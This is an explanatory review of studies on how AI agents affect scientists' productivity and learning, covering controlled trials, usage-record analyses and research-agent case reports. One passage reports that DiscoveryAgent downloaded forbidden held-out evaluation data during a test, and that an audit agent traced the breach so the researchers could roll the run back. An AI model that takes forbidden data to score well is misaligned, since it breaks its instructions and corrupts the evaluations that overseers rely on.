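METR has tried other methods in the meantime. In a separate note from February, METR (2026) estimated from records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code that the agent cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because people choose which tasks to give an agent, including some they would not otherwise have done. For example, an agent that builds a dashboard in ten minutes saves a week of work only if someone would otherwise have spent a week building it by hand.

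For this reason METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, how much more value they were creating with AI as well as how much faster they worked. The question about value is better, but the answers are still self-reports, which METR's own trial gives good reason to distrust.

### What people can do afterwards

In fields other than research, experiments have often found that beginners gain the most from AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, review studies of call-centre work, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less skilled workers improved more than skilled ones. They also mention an exception, in which advice from GPT-4 improved the results of small-business owners in Kenya who were already doing well and worsened the results of those who were not. Research is probably closer to running a business than to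 answering support calls, because the researcher has to decide which advice to follow.

An improvement may also disappear when the AI is taken away. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who found that AI let consultants without technical training do data-science tasks, but that they lost this ability when they lost access. Wiles and colleagues called the AI an "exoskeleton". That may be enough for a cross-domain expert like the ecologist, who needs the birds identified and has no plans to become a programmer, but a student who is supposed to become a scientist needs skills that remain without the AI.

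Shen and Tamkin, both working with Anthropic, tested directly whether AI interferes with learning. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

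The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so the average person in the group without AI would have outscored roughly three-quarters of the group with it. Because each group had only 26 people, a rough 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from a small effect (0.2) to a very large one (1.3).

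The AI group saved almost no time in return. They took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Still, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from this. This gap is the most harmful one for future supervisors of agents, because finding errors is the work they will still have to do themselves.

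However, some participants who had AI learned a good deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants by how they used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
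| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the score of people who had no AI, but they took nearly as long. Those who handed all the work to the AI finished about five minutes sooner than the group without AI and scored 28 points lower.

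These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask about concepts may simply be better learners, so the table doesn't prove that a student would learn more by copying the habit, and Shen and Tamkin don't claim that it does. But asking the AI to explain its code takes a student only a few minutes, so it is worth doing even on fairly weak evidence.

The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, although they sent it many messages. A supervisor who looked only at how much a student interacted with an agent would have wrongly concluded that they were engaged.

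Overall, the AI group had some idea of what they had missed. They found the tasks easier than the other group did but rated their own learning lower, and they also scored lower on the quiz. This is somewhat at odds with the evidence for illusions of understanding. It suggests that people learning a tool can sometimes tell when they have skipped the learning, even if people doing familiar work can't tell that they have lost time.

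Research students routinely learn unfamiliar tools, so the task applies to them better than most. The participants are less comparable to students, because although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four for three years or less. Still, scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, a pressure many students would recognise. They also tested participants within minutes, so it is unclear whether the gap would last a month.

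The assistant was a chatbot, much weaker than today's agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people at least have to think about a problem to ask a chatbot about it. This is a plausible guess, but their experiment did not test it. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (August 2026) also considers the effort of asking for help. People solved logic puzzles without AI, then with simulated AI help available on request, then without it again. They asked more often when asking took less effort, and those who asked did worse in the final round. People who struggle are more likely to ask, so the help may not explain all of that difference. Still, it would be easy to try a small obstacle with students, such as having them write down their own attempt before asking.

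*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern across controlled learning experiments, with AI often raising performance on the task at hand while later unaided performance stays flat or falls. Outcomes vary a great deal with how people interact with the AI. The paper also explains why this is hard to study in real workplaces. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they do with skills they already have. Experiments can measure the growth of new skills but are small and short, so neither source shows whether AI is eroding learning at scale.

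### Looking for errors with an audit agent

If juniors are bad at catching an agent's errors, a second agent might help them. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this idea and reports a small experiment on its users.

DiscoveryAgent divides a project into rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis, and works by itself within a round. A "director" agent decides what to do next and sends requests, usually up to 10 or 25 per round, to other agents that write code, analyse data or search the literature. Another agent criticises the work along the way.

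Between rounds, the system proposes several hypotheses based on what it has found so far, and the scientist can accept one, edit it, ask for others or write a new one. The scientist can also add standing instructions, such as to avoid claims about causes. This setup is meant to let experts focus on choosing the direction, which agents do badly, and leave the coding to the agents.

After every request, the system also saves a checkpoint containing the request, the result, the agents' messages and the exact state of the code. In Agent Laboratory, "checkpoint" meant a pause for the user. A scientist who finds a mistake in the sixth round can use the saved checkpoint to go back to the end of the fifth and continue from there.

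Nobody will read all those records, so Queen and colleagues provide audit agents, which take no part in the research. An audit agent can search the checkpoints and the code, and a scientist can ask it where a number came from, why the system dropped an analysis, or whether the paper describes the method correctly. When used for steering and review, it can read the records but not change them.

One audit found that DiscoveryAgent, during a test on predicting how mutations affect proteins, had downloaded the data reserved for the final evaluation, although its instructions forbade this. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round. Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, blocked the source and reran the later rounds.

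Queen and colleagues also compared an autonomous run on this protein problem with one steered by an experienced machine-learning scientist. The steered run's predictions had a typical correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous run, and were more accurate on 134 of 217 datasets. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a co-pilot and the same system in autonomous mode. However, the steered run also used a stronger model for most of its coding and had a different research budget, so they do not attribute the improvement to steering alone.

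In three case studies, an astronomer steered the system to a model for spotting nearby galaxies, an economist to a finding that home insurance in Florida increasingly burdens poorer owners, and a computational biologist to a class of immune-cell genes linked to autoimmune disease. All three had to correct the system, for instance when it began making causal claims about insurance or treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters.

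The experiment on reviewing tested whether audit agents help people find errors. Queen and colleagues had an LLM write a paper about an earlier stage of the protein project, then planted 36 errors that misreported what the code or records showed. They left out errors that were too obvious or that nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed. Eight machine-learning researchers each had one hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, got the paper and the code but were not allowed to use any AI. The other four also got the checkpoints and an audit agent.

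| | Paper and code, no AI | With an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors found per person | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Queen and colleagues say that people with audit agents found 14 times as many errors, and elsewhere that they did nine times as well. Both figures come from this table. The first is the ratio of errors found per person (3.50 to 0.25), and the second is the ratio of the shares of reported problems that matched a planted error (42.4 to 4.8 percent). The first is larger because people with an audit agent also reported about 1.6 times as many problems.

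Both ratios depend heavily on the single error that the four people without AI found together. If they had found two, the ratio of 14 would have been seven. Four people per group is also too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary. A result of 14 errors to one is still hard to attribute to luck alone, unless random assignment happened to put the best reviewers in one group.

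The ratios also hide how many errors everyone missed. With an audit agent, the average reviewer found three or four of the 36 in an hour and left more than 90 percent of them in the paper. (The reports that matched no planted error were not necessarily wrong, since a paper written by an LLM may well have had faults of its own.)

A fairer comparison would have let the other group use an ordinary chatbot. The experiment shows that an AI with full access to the records beats no AI, but it can't show whether the records or the AI made the difference. A separate test without people suggests that the records matter. Queen and colleagues gave auditing agents lists of 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars, with 25 of the claims altered. They scored each agent from 0 to 1, and an agent could score high only by catching most false claims and rarely flagging true ones as false.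 The best agent scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone.

That agent did far better than the human reviewers, perhaps partly because it had a list of claims and had to judge every one, while the reviewers had to decide for themselves what to ask about. A student with an audit agent might do better by listing every claim in a draft and having the agent check each one, although nobody has tested this.

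The experiment provides little evidence about junior researchers in particular. The description "machine-learning researchers" covers both first-year students and senior scientists, and groups of four are too small to separate the effects on each. One episode hints that experience helps when checking an agent's work. An audit agent reported a numerical error that did not exist, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that explained the number. A less confident reviewer might have accepted the claim and changed the number.

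All the planted errors were also mismatches between the paper and the record, which a search of the record can reveal. Neither searching the record nor rerunning the code shows whether the analysis answers the right question.

### The study that MIT disowned

Until May 2025, anyone who wanted evidence about AI and working scientists would probably have started with *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT. It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large American company, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output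 while the bottom third gained almost nothing, because the best could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

After reviewing this paper, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had reported a randomised comparison in a real laboratory, with a large sample and a clear answer on whether AI helps the less able. Prominent economists had praised it and newspapers had covered it before MIT's announcement. MIT also said that the author was no longer at the university, but it cited student privacy and did not explain what it had found.

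If nobody can vouch for the paper's data, its numbers are not evidence for or against its main claim, that AI is more useful to people who already have good judgement. The claim fits many of the arguments for caution about junior researchers, but that doesn't make the paper suggestive evidence for it.

The company in the paper was anonymous, so outsiders could not ask it whether the experiment had happened. The four experiments above are much smaller and their results are less tidy, but readers can check more about them. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the work began and had an independent statistician do the random draw. METR has released the data from both of its trials, including the one it considers unreliable. Shen and Tamkin preregistered their plan and published annotated transcripts of what participants did on screen. Queen and colleagues have published DiscoveryAgent's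 code.

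## What usage records and surveys show about scientists' work with AI

Controlled experiments cover small groups doing short or narrow tasks, while AI companies have records of what many thousands of scientists ask their products to do in an ordinary week. In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an analysis of such records together with a survey of scientists.

Usage records are good evidence of which work scientists hand over to AI. They can't show whether anyone did better with AI than without it, because they don't contain the same project done both ways. To judge that, the companies rely on scientists' estimates of their own productivity.

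### Three companies and their users

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, took about 15 million anonymised exchanges with Google's Gemini models and removed those that did not look like scientific work. They work at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages from academics who had joined an OpenAI programme that gives them free access. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers research sessions from August and September.

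| Study | Records | Whose records | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues (Google) | About 15 million Gemini exchanges before filtering | Gemini users who seem to be doing scientific work | 637 scientists |
| Liao and colleagues (OpenAI) | More than 580,000 messages to ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | 1,819 academics in the free programme | 251 of the participants |
| Anthropic | 128,914 Claude sessions and 78,135 Claude Code sessions | People on personal plans | 528 scientists |

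Both studies probably overrepresent people who like AI. OpenAI's participants had signed up for more access to it, and Anthropic's survey respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists who tried an agent, found it useless and stopped would rarely appear in either study.

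Many scientists who use AI do not use agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents. Agent adoption has probably risen since, but many scientists who are asked in a survey how much "AI" helps them will be thinking of a chatbot.

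Google's filter may also remove many students' exchanges, because its first step discards those that look educational. A doctoral student's request for Gemini to explain a statistical method could easily be discarded, even though learning the method is part of the research.

To protect privacy, the OpenAI and Anthropic teams saw only the categories that software assigned to conversations, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels (Park 2026, *Anthropic's Report on 200,000 Research Sessions*). The classifier chose the right field for 83 percent of them and the right task, from a list of more than 7,000, for 69 percent. Excluding transcripts that still contained the label's wording lowered its accuracy on tasks to 64 percent. Anthropic's broad results hardly changed when it kept only the sessions the classifier was confident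 about, so the shares for large categories are probably sound, though the figures for single tasks are less reliable.

All three companies sell the products they studied. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, and the other two authors also work there. The free programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Still, the companies published some unflattering results, including complaints about checking. Anthropic has also begun letting outsiders study its records. *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic therefore didn't control the questions, but the groups still depended on it for the data.

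### What scientists hand over

Anthropic compared the share of sessions devoted to each kind of research work with the share of research time scientists spend on it. These are four of its eight categories, with figures from Park and EconoTimes.

| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
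| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The figures in the time column are estimates, not recorded working hours, because they come from a dataset of research tasks that one of the report's authors helped build with an LLM. They leave out teaching, reviewing and other work, which together make up 63 percent of a researcher's time according to the dataset.

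Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in both products. Liao and colleagues also found that much of scientists' AI use involved text. Reading and learning made up 28 percent of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27 percent, according to *What Do Scientists Use AI For?* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general LLMs for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions in their own field, such as the shape of a protein.

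Scientists use AI heavily for writing, where polished output is easiest to mistake for progress. They may still be using their time well, but session counts don't measure the quality of individual drafts or analyses.

Scientists also use AI less for the work they consider most important. In Anthropic's survey, they ranked generating ideas and gathering data first and second for their effect on research results, but both take up a smaller share of AI sessions than of research time. Gathering data often means handling samples or seeing patients, which a chatbot can't do. The gap for ideas is harder to explain, but Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or find AI poor at it, and that the classifier may have labelled some sessions that included talk about ideas as something else.

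Some fields use agents far more than others. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 percent of the Claude Code research sessions. The subset who work on AI and machine learning are 1.2 percent of the world's researchers and account for 15.2 percent of all the sessions. An average over these sessions is therefore weak evidence of how chemists or clinicians use agents.

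The OpenAI records also include uses that journals may not know about. More than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to *580,000 ChatGPT Messages Reveal How Scientists Use AI* (Xu, 2026), which summarises a Nature report with comments from outside researchers. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, found this worrying because many journals restrict or ban AI in peer review. However, the classifier might confuse refereeing someone else's paper with getting comments on one's own draft, and nobody read the messages to check. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist in Copenhagen, pointed to a large gap between how much scientists write with AI and how often they declare it.

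### Who proposes the ideas

According to OpenAI's summary of *Science at the Frontier*, 68 percent of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's figure of about 4 percent, because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted sessions. A scientist needed only three messages about ideas to be included in the 68 percent, and participants sent an average of about 320 messages each, so three messages would be less than 1 percent of that average. Both results are consistent with most scientists discussing ideas with AI occasionally.

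In these discussions, the scientist usually brings the idea. In about 36 percent of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, and in about 35 percent they supplied a specific question and asked for help with it. They asked it to propose the research question in about 23 percent. (The classifier couldn't place the remaining 6 percent.)

Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were still exploring a direction often asked the AI what to investigate, whereas those working on a specific question typically supplied it themselves. Asking the AI for directions seems reasonable for experienced scientists, who can discard most of the suggestions and pursue one. A junior researcher who asks at the same stage has less basis for deciding which to discard.

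Bik warned that scientists who get ideas from AI may crowd into the same popular topics. Google's survey gives this some support, because scientists reported a tilt towards safer questions. Bao and colleagues had already found that scientists prefer the AI's safer hypotheses, so the tilt may come partly from scientists' own choices. Liao told Nature that an important open question is how many of the AI's ideas survive into finished papers and what effect they have there. Until someone traces that, the value of these conversations can't be judged from the 68 percent figure, which measures only how common they are.

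### How often scientists question the answer

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of requests. The rate was 38 percent for writing, and 34 percent both for research software and for analysing evidence and theory.

Scientists can check an answer without leaving a message in the record, by running the code, opening the cited paper or asking a colleague, so the two-thirds of answers with no follow-up were not necessarily accepted unchecked. Follow-ups also include requests to make a paragraph shorter, so they don't always mean that the scientist caught an error. The measure shows that scientists steer the work, so much of this use is closer to a co-pilot than to autonomous mode.

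Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise. This is mildly reassuring, because wrong answers to such requests are presumably the hardest to spot. But scientists may also have followed up because the AI answered these requests worse, or because they needed several attempts to explain what they wanted.

Liao and colleagues compare AI use across three age groups (18 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 and over), but age is an imperfect measure of experience. Most doctoral students would fall into the youngest group, but so would some postdocs, and a 45-year-old chemist who has just started programming is a beginner at checking code. Age also doesn't explain why people behave differently. A young scientist who rarely follows up might write better requests or might not notice mistakes. One who follows up constantly could be checking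 carefully, or could resemble the people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who kept asking the AI to fix their code and learned the least. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know whether the final answer was right and whether the scientist could explain it.

### Hours saved, by the scientists' own count

The scientists in Google's survey said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half use some form of AI every day.

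OpenAI asked its participants to compare times for work of equal quality:

speed ratio = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

The overall ratio was about 1.9, so a task that takes 10 hours with AI would supposedly take 19 without it. The ratio was highest for research software, at 2.83, about 2 for developing ideas, and lowest for managing research, at 1.35.

The two surveys are roughly compatible. At a ratio of 1.9, a scientist who works with AI for about eight hours a week would save seven hours. But both groups of users could be wrong. Alex Glynn, a researcher at the University of Louisville, told Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. METR's first trial supports this, since its programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

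The ranking of tasks is more believable than the size of the reported time savings. A scientist may not know whether code takes a half or a third of the time it used to, but can probably tell that AI helps more with code than with a budget. If the bias in these estimates is similar for all tasks, the ranking will still be correct. METR's result is a reason for caution even about the ranking, though, because its participants misjudged how AI affected their programming.

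The time saving that scientists report also depends on whether they count the time spent checking AI output. Someone who remembers the quick draft better than the slow check will overstate the saving. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists spend substantial time verifying AI output. In OpenAI's survey, 45.4 percent named the time needed to check and correct answers as a difficulty, making it the most commonly named problem. Asking about "equal quality" should prompt people to include this time, if they read the question carefully.

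These complaints are probably better evidence than the reported time savings, because the respondents had chosen to use AI and were mostly enthusiastic about it, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems. A junior researcher who doesn't know which checks to run will spend less time checking and may report saving more time than a careful expert does.

In an OpenAI survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with it. The result therefore measures expectations about a hypothetical discovery, not time saved. About 22 percent expected the discovery within three years, and half expected it to take four to seven. The 98 percent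 would also include anyone who thought AI might bring it forward by a single year. In mathematics and statistics, 31 percent expected the discovery within three years, compared with 10 percent in engineering, possibly because engineers often have to build things.

When OpenAI asked people why discovery would speed up, 52 percent of the reasons they gave were about finishing research tasks faster, and 23 percent were about finding more promising questions. But finishing tasks faster brings discoveries forward only if the rest of the project doesn't hold them up.

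### More ideas than anyone can test

In Google's survey, about 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. This is some of the best available evidence for the bottleneck critics predicted. Codreanu and colleagues also conclude that bottlenecks are shifting towards physical experiments and validation.

The survey is evidence of what scientists perceive, but it has no comparison group of similar laboratories without AI, and backlogs also grow when a grant ends or a technician leaves. A longer backlog may not be bad if it lets a laboratory choose better hypotheses to test. The quarter of scientists whose backlog shrank may have used AI to speed up testing, which is more plausible in computational fields.

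If gathering data takes 28.6 percent of research time, as Anthropic's figures suggest, research could go at most about 3.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.286), even if AI did everything else instantly. The limit varies by field, since some scientists can download their data while others must wait for patients to return. In Anthropic's economic model of this, which it presents as a set of scenarios and not a forecast, current AI capabilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, which involve little physical work. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output would rise as much as 15- or 16-fold.

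An agent might improve a project even where it can't shorten the wait for data. A student waiting for samples could simulate the data with an agent's help and discover that the planned sample size is too small.

### Directing technical work without being a programmer

Scientists in Google's survey reported that AI gives them more insights from across fields. That is encouraging for cross-domain experts, but people are less able to judge insights from outside their own field. A separate study of coding sessions at least looks for signs that the work succeeded.

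Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The users came from all occupations, with life, physical and social scientists among the five largest groups. In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was complete. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

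Anthropic had a model read each transcript and judge whether the user got what they wanted. A success counted as verified only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, code the user had saved to the project or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. The two groups reached at least partial success 89 and 88 percent of the time, respectively.

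People outside software occupations can evidently direct an agent through programming work. The result doesn't quite show that people with no coding training can, because Anthropic inferred users' occupations, not their training. A physicist who has written simulations for 20 years would count as outside software. People who would feel lost using a coding agent may also never open one, and those outside software may choose easier tasks.

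Success was more closely related to knowledge of the subject than to occupation. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language rates as a beginner.

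| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and whether the user works in software. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediates, while experts do only slightly better than intermediates. If expertise causes the difference, a scientist entering a new field needs a working grasp of it more than mastery, and a few weeks of learning the basics before using an agent could help.

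Claude also did more work per prompt for experts, taking about 12 actions after a typical prompt, compared with five for novices. The gap appears within every kind of work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the user's occupation and other differences between sessions, each step up the expertise scale still came with 9 percent more actions per prompt, or about 40 percent more over the four steps from novice to expert.

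One problem with the central comparison is that Anthropic took both the expertise rating and the success rating from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the session is then more likely to contain passing tests, which count as evidence of success. A session that goes badly may also make the user look confused. Some of the relationship between expertise and success could therefore come from the method. The large difference in how often people gave up is harder to explain this way, although a user who gives up early has had less chance to show what they know.

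Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happened after a session, including whether anyone used the code. This is a serious limitation for science. If some of the ecologist's test recordings of birds leaked into the training data, the program would still run and its accuracy would look excellent, so the session would probably count as a verified success. The ecologist would find out only when the classifier failed at a new site.

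The ecologist's case also shows why a single expertise rating can mislead. Like the accountant, the ecologist knows what a right answer looks like, but like the engineer with the unfamiliar language, doesn't know how the method usually fails. Anthropic's results support letting such a person direct the agent on the parts they can judge, but are weaker evidence about the rest.

A first-year student is more likely than the ecologist to be a novice on both counts, and so more likely to have sessions that fail or to give up partway. Even a successful session would not show that the student had learned anything. If a student pastes in an error message, waits for the tests to pass and thanks the agent, the session counts as a verified success even if the student could not explain the fix.

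## Reports from scientists and teams who worked with agents

Usage records show which work scientists hand over to AI, but not what happens after the session ends. A case report can follow a project further, sometimes as far as the laboratory test of the agent's idea. Schwartz's account does this for one physics calculation, and many of the other detailed accounts come from biology. On the same day in May 2026, Nature published papers on two research agents, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse.

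### How Co-Scientist chooses an idea

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a scientist's research goal in plain language and returns a research proposal built on its highest-ranked hypotheses. A supervisor agent plans the work and divides it among several others, all running on Gemini models. One proposes hypotheses based on the literature, and another groups similar ones so that the search covers more than variations on a single idea. A "reflection" agent criticises each hypothesis as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in simulated debates, and an "evolution" agent combines and rewrites the winners before the next round of debates.

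The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the usual chess version, a player's expected score against an opponent is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. After each game, the player's rating changes by a constant, often 32, multiplied by the actual score minus the expected score. A hypothesis rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1,400, so a win would raise its rating by about 24 points. These ratings let the system sort a long list without comparing every pair.

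In Co-Scientist, an LLM decides which hypotheses win, so a high rating means that a hypothesis does well in arguments between LLMs. Google DeepMind says most of the system's computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases, which should remove some bad ones. But Bao and colleagues found that LLMs' ratings of hypotheses correlate only weakly with scientists' ratings, which are themselves a poor substitute for an experiment.

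### Two searches for drugs

One experiment in the Nature paper tested possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, explains that Co-Scientist proposed existing medicines and other compounds that might treat it, and researchers chose some to test. They used four leukaemia cell lines and one non-cancerous line, because a compound that poisons every cell could otherwise look like a cancer drug. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against one leukaemia line and less active against two others.

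A result like this can justify further experiments, but many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments. Thakur doesn't describe a matching set of compounds that a pharmacologist chose without the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether Co-Scientist improved the selection.

Peltz's study of liver scarring, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), compared proteins that Co-Scientist picked as targets with ones that Peltz picked after reading the literature. Co-Scientist had two successes and Peltz had none, but this result leaves out much of what people contributed. The researchers had already chosen the area to search when they asked Co-Scientist specifically about epigenomic changes, which affect how active genes are without changing the DNA sequence.

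The team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They had engineered the organoids so that cells producing collagen, the main material of scars, would glow. They added each drug together with a protein that triggers scarring. Then they measured the glow, and counted the cells to see whether the drug was toxic.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
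|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 | Blocked scarring without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | All three blocked scarring without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | Did not reduce scarring, and was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | Did not reduce scarring |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | Did not reduce scarring |

Peltz had good reason to choose EZH2, because drugs against it had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. Its failure in human tissue may be due more to the limits of mouse models than to Peltz's judgement. The comparison is still more informative than most, since both sets of ideas went through the same test and one of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment.

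Tests in the organoids quickly showed that one of Co-Scientist's three targets was a dead end. A student in that laboratory could probably have used the suggestions safely, because the experiment would have caught the bad one, but a student without such a test would have had no way to choose among three plausible targets. Co-Scientist also suggested measuring gene activity in single cells. This takes only a sentence to propose, but Guan and colleagues then collected data from 613,826 cells.

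### The bacterial puzzle with a known answer

In early 2025, microbiologists at Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they did this because new hypotheses might have taken years to check.

The team asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The pieces of DNA the team studied can build their own heads but not tails, so they cannot enter a new cell on their own. O'Hare's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports the team's answer that these pieces take tails from unrelated phages. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so taking different tails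 lets the DNA enter different species.

The team had not yet published this result because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). José Penadés, who co-led the work, gave Co-Scientist a short prompt, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's answer. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reported that Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his research, and that Google said it did not.

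Co-Scientist did, however, have a strong clue. It had the Imperial team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. The team assumed at the time that the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that everything needed for the answer was already in print, but scattered. Combining scattered findings is useful, and an agent working without a team's assumption may suggest a possibility the team has ruled out, but this is a smaller achievement than solving the problem from nothing.

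The comparison between two days and many years is also misleading because the years included the experiments that showed the answer was right. Co-Scientist did not do those experiments, and the team would still have had to run them if it had received the hypothesis at the start. Tiago Dias da Costa, the other leader of the work, compared the agent's help to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark, according to Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper. That suggests a much smaller time saving than the headlines did, though it is one scientist's estimate.

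Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis immediately because he knew the answer. He found the other four highest-ranked hypotheses sensible too, so a student given all five would have had to choose which one to spend a year on. Following the ranking would have worked this time, but one correct first choice is little evidence of how often the ranking is right.

Co-Scientist's lower-ranked hypotheses may be a better test. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of these hypotheses led to new research in the team's laboratories. Nobody knew in advance whether they were correct, so a success would show that Co-Scientist had changed the team's work for the better.

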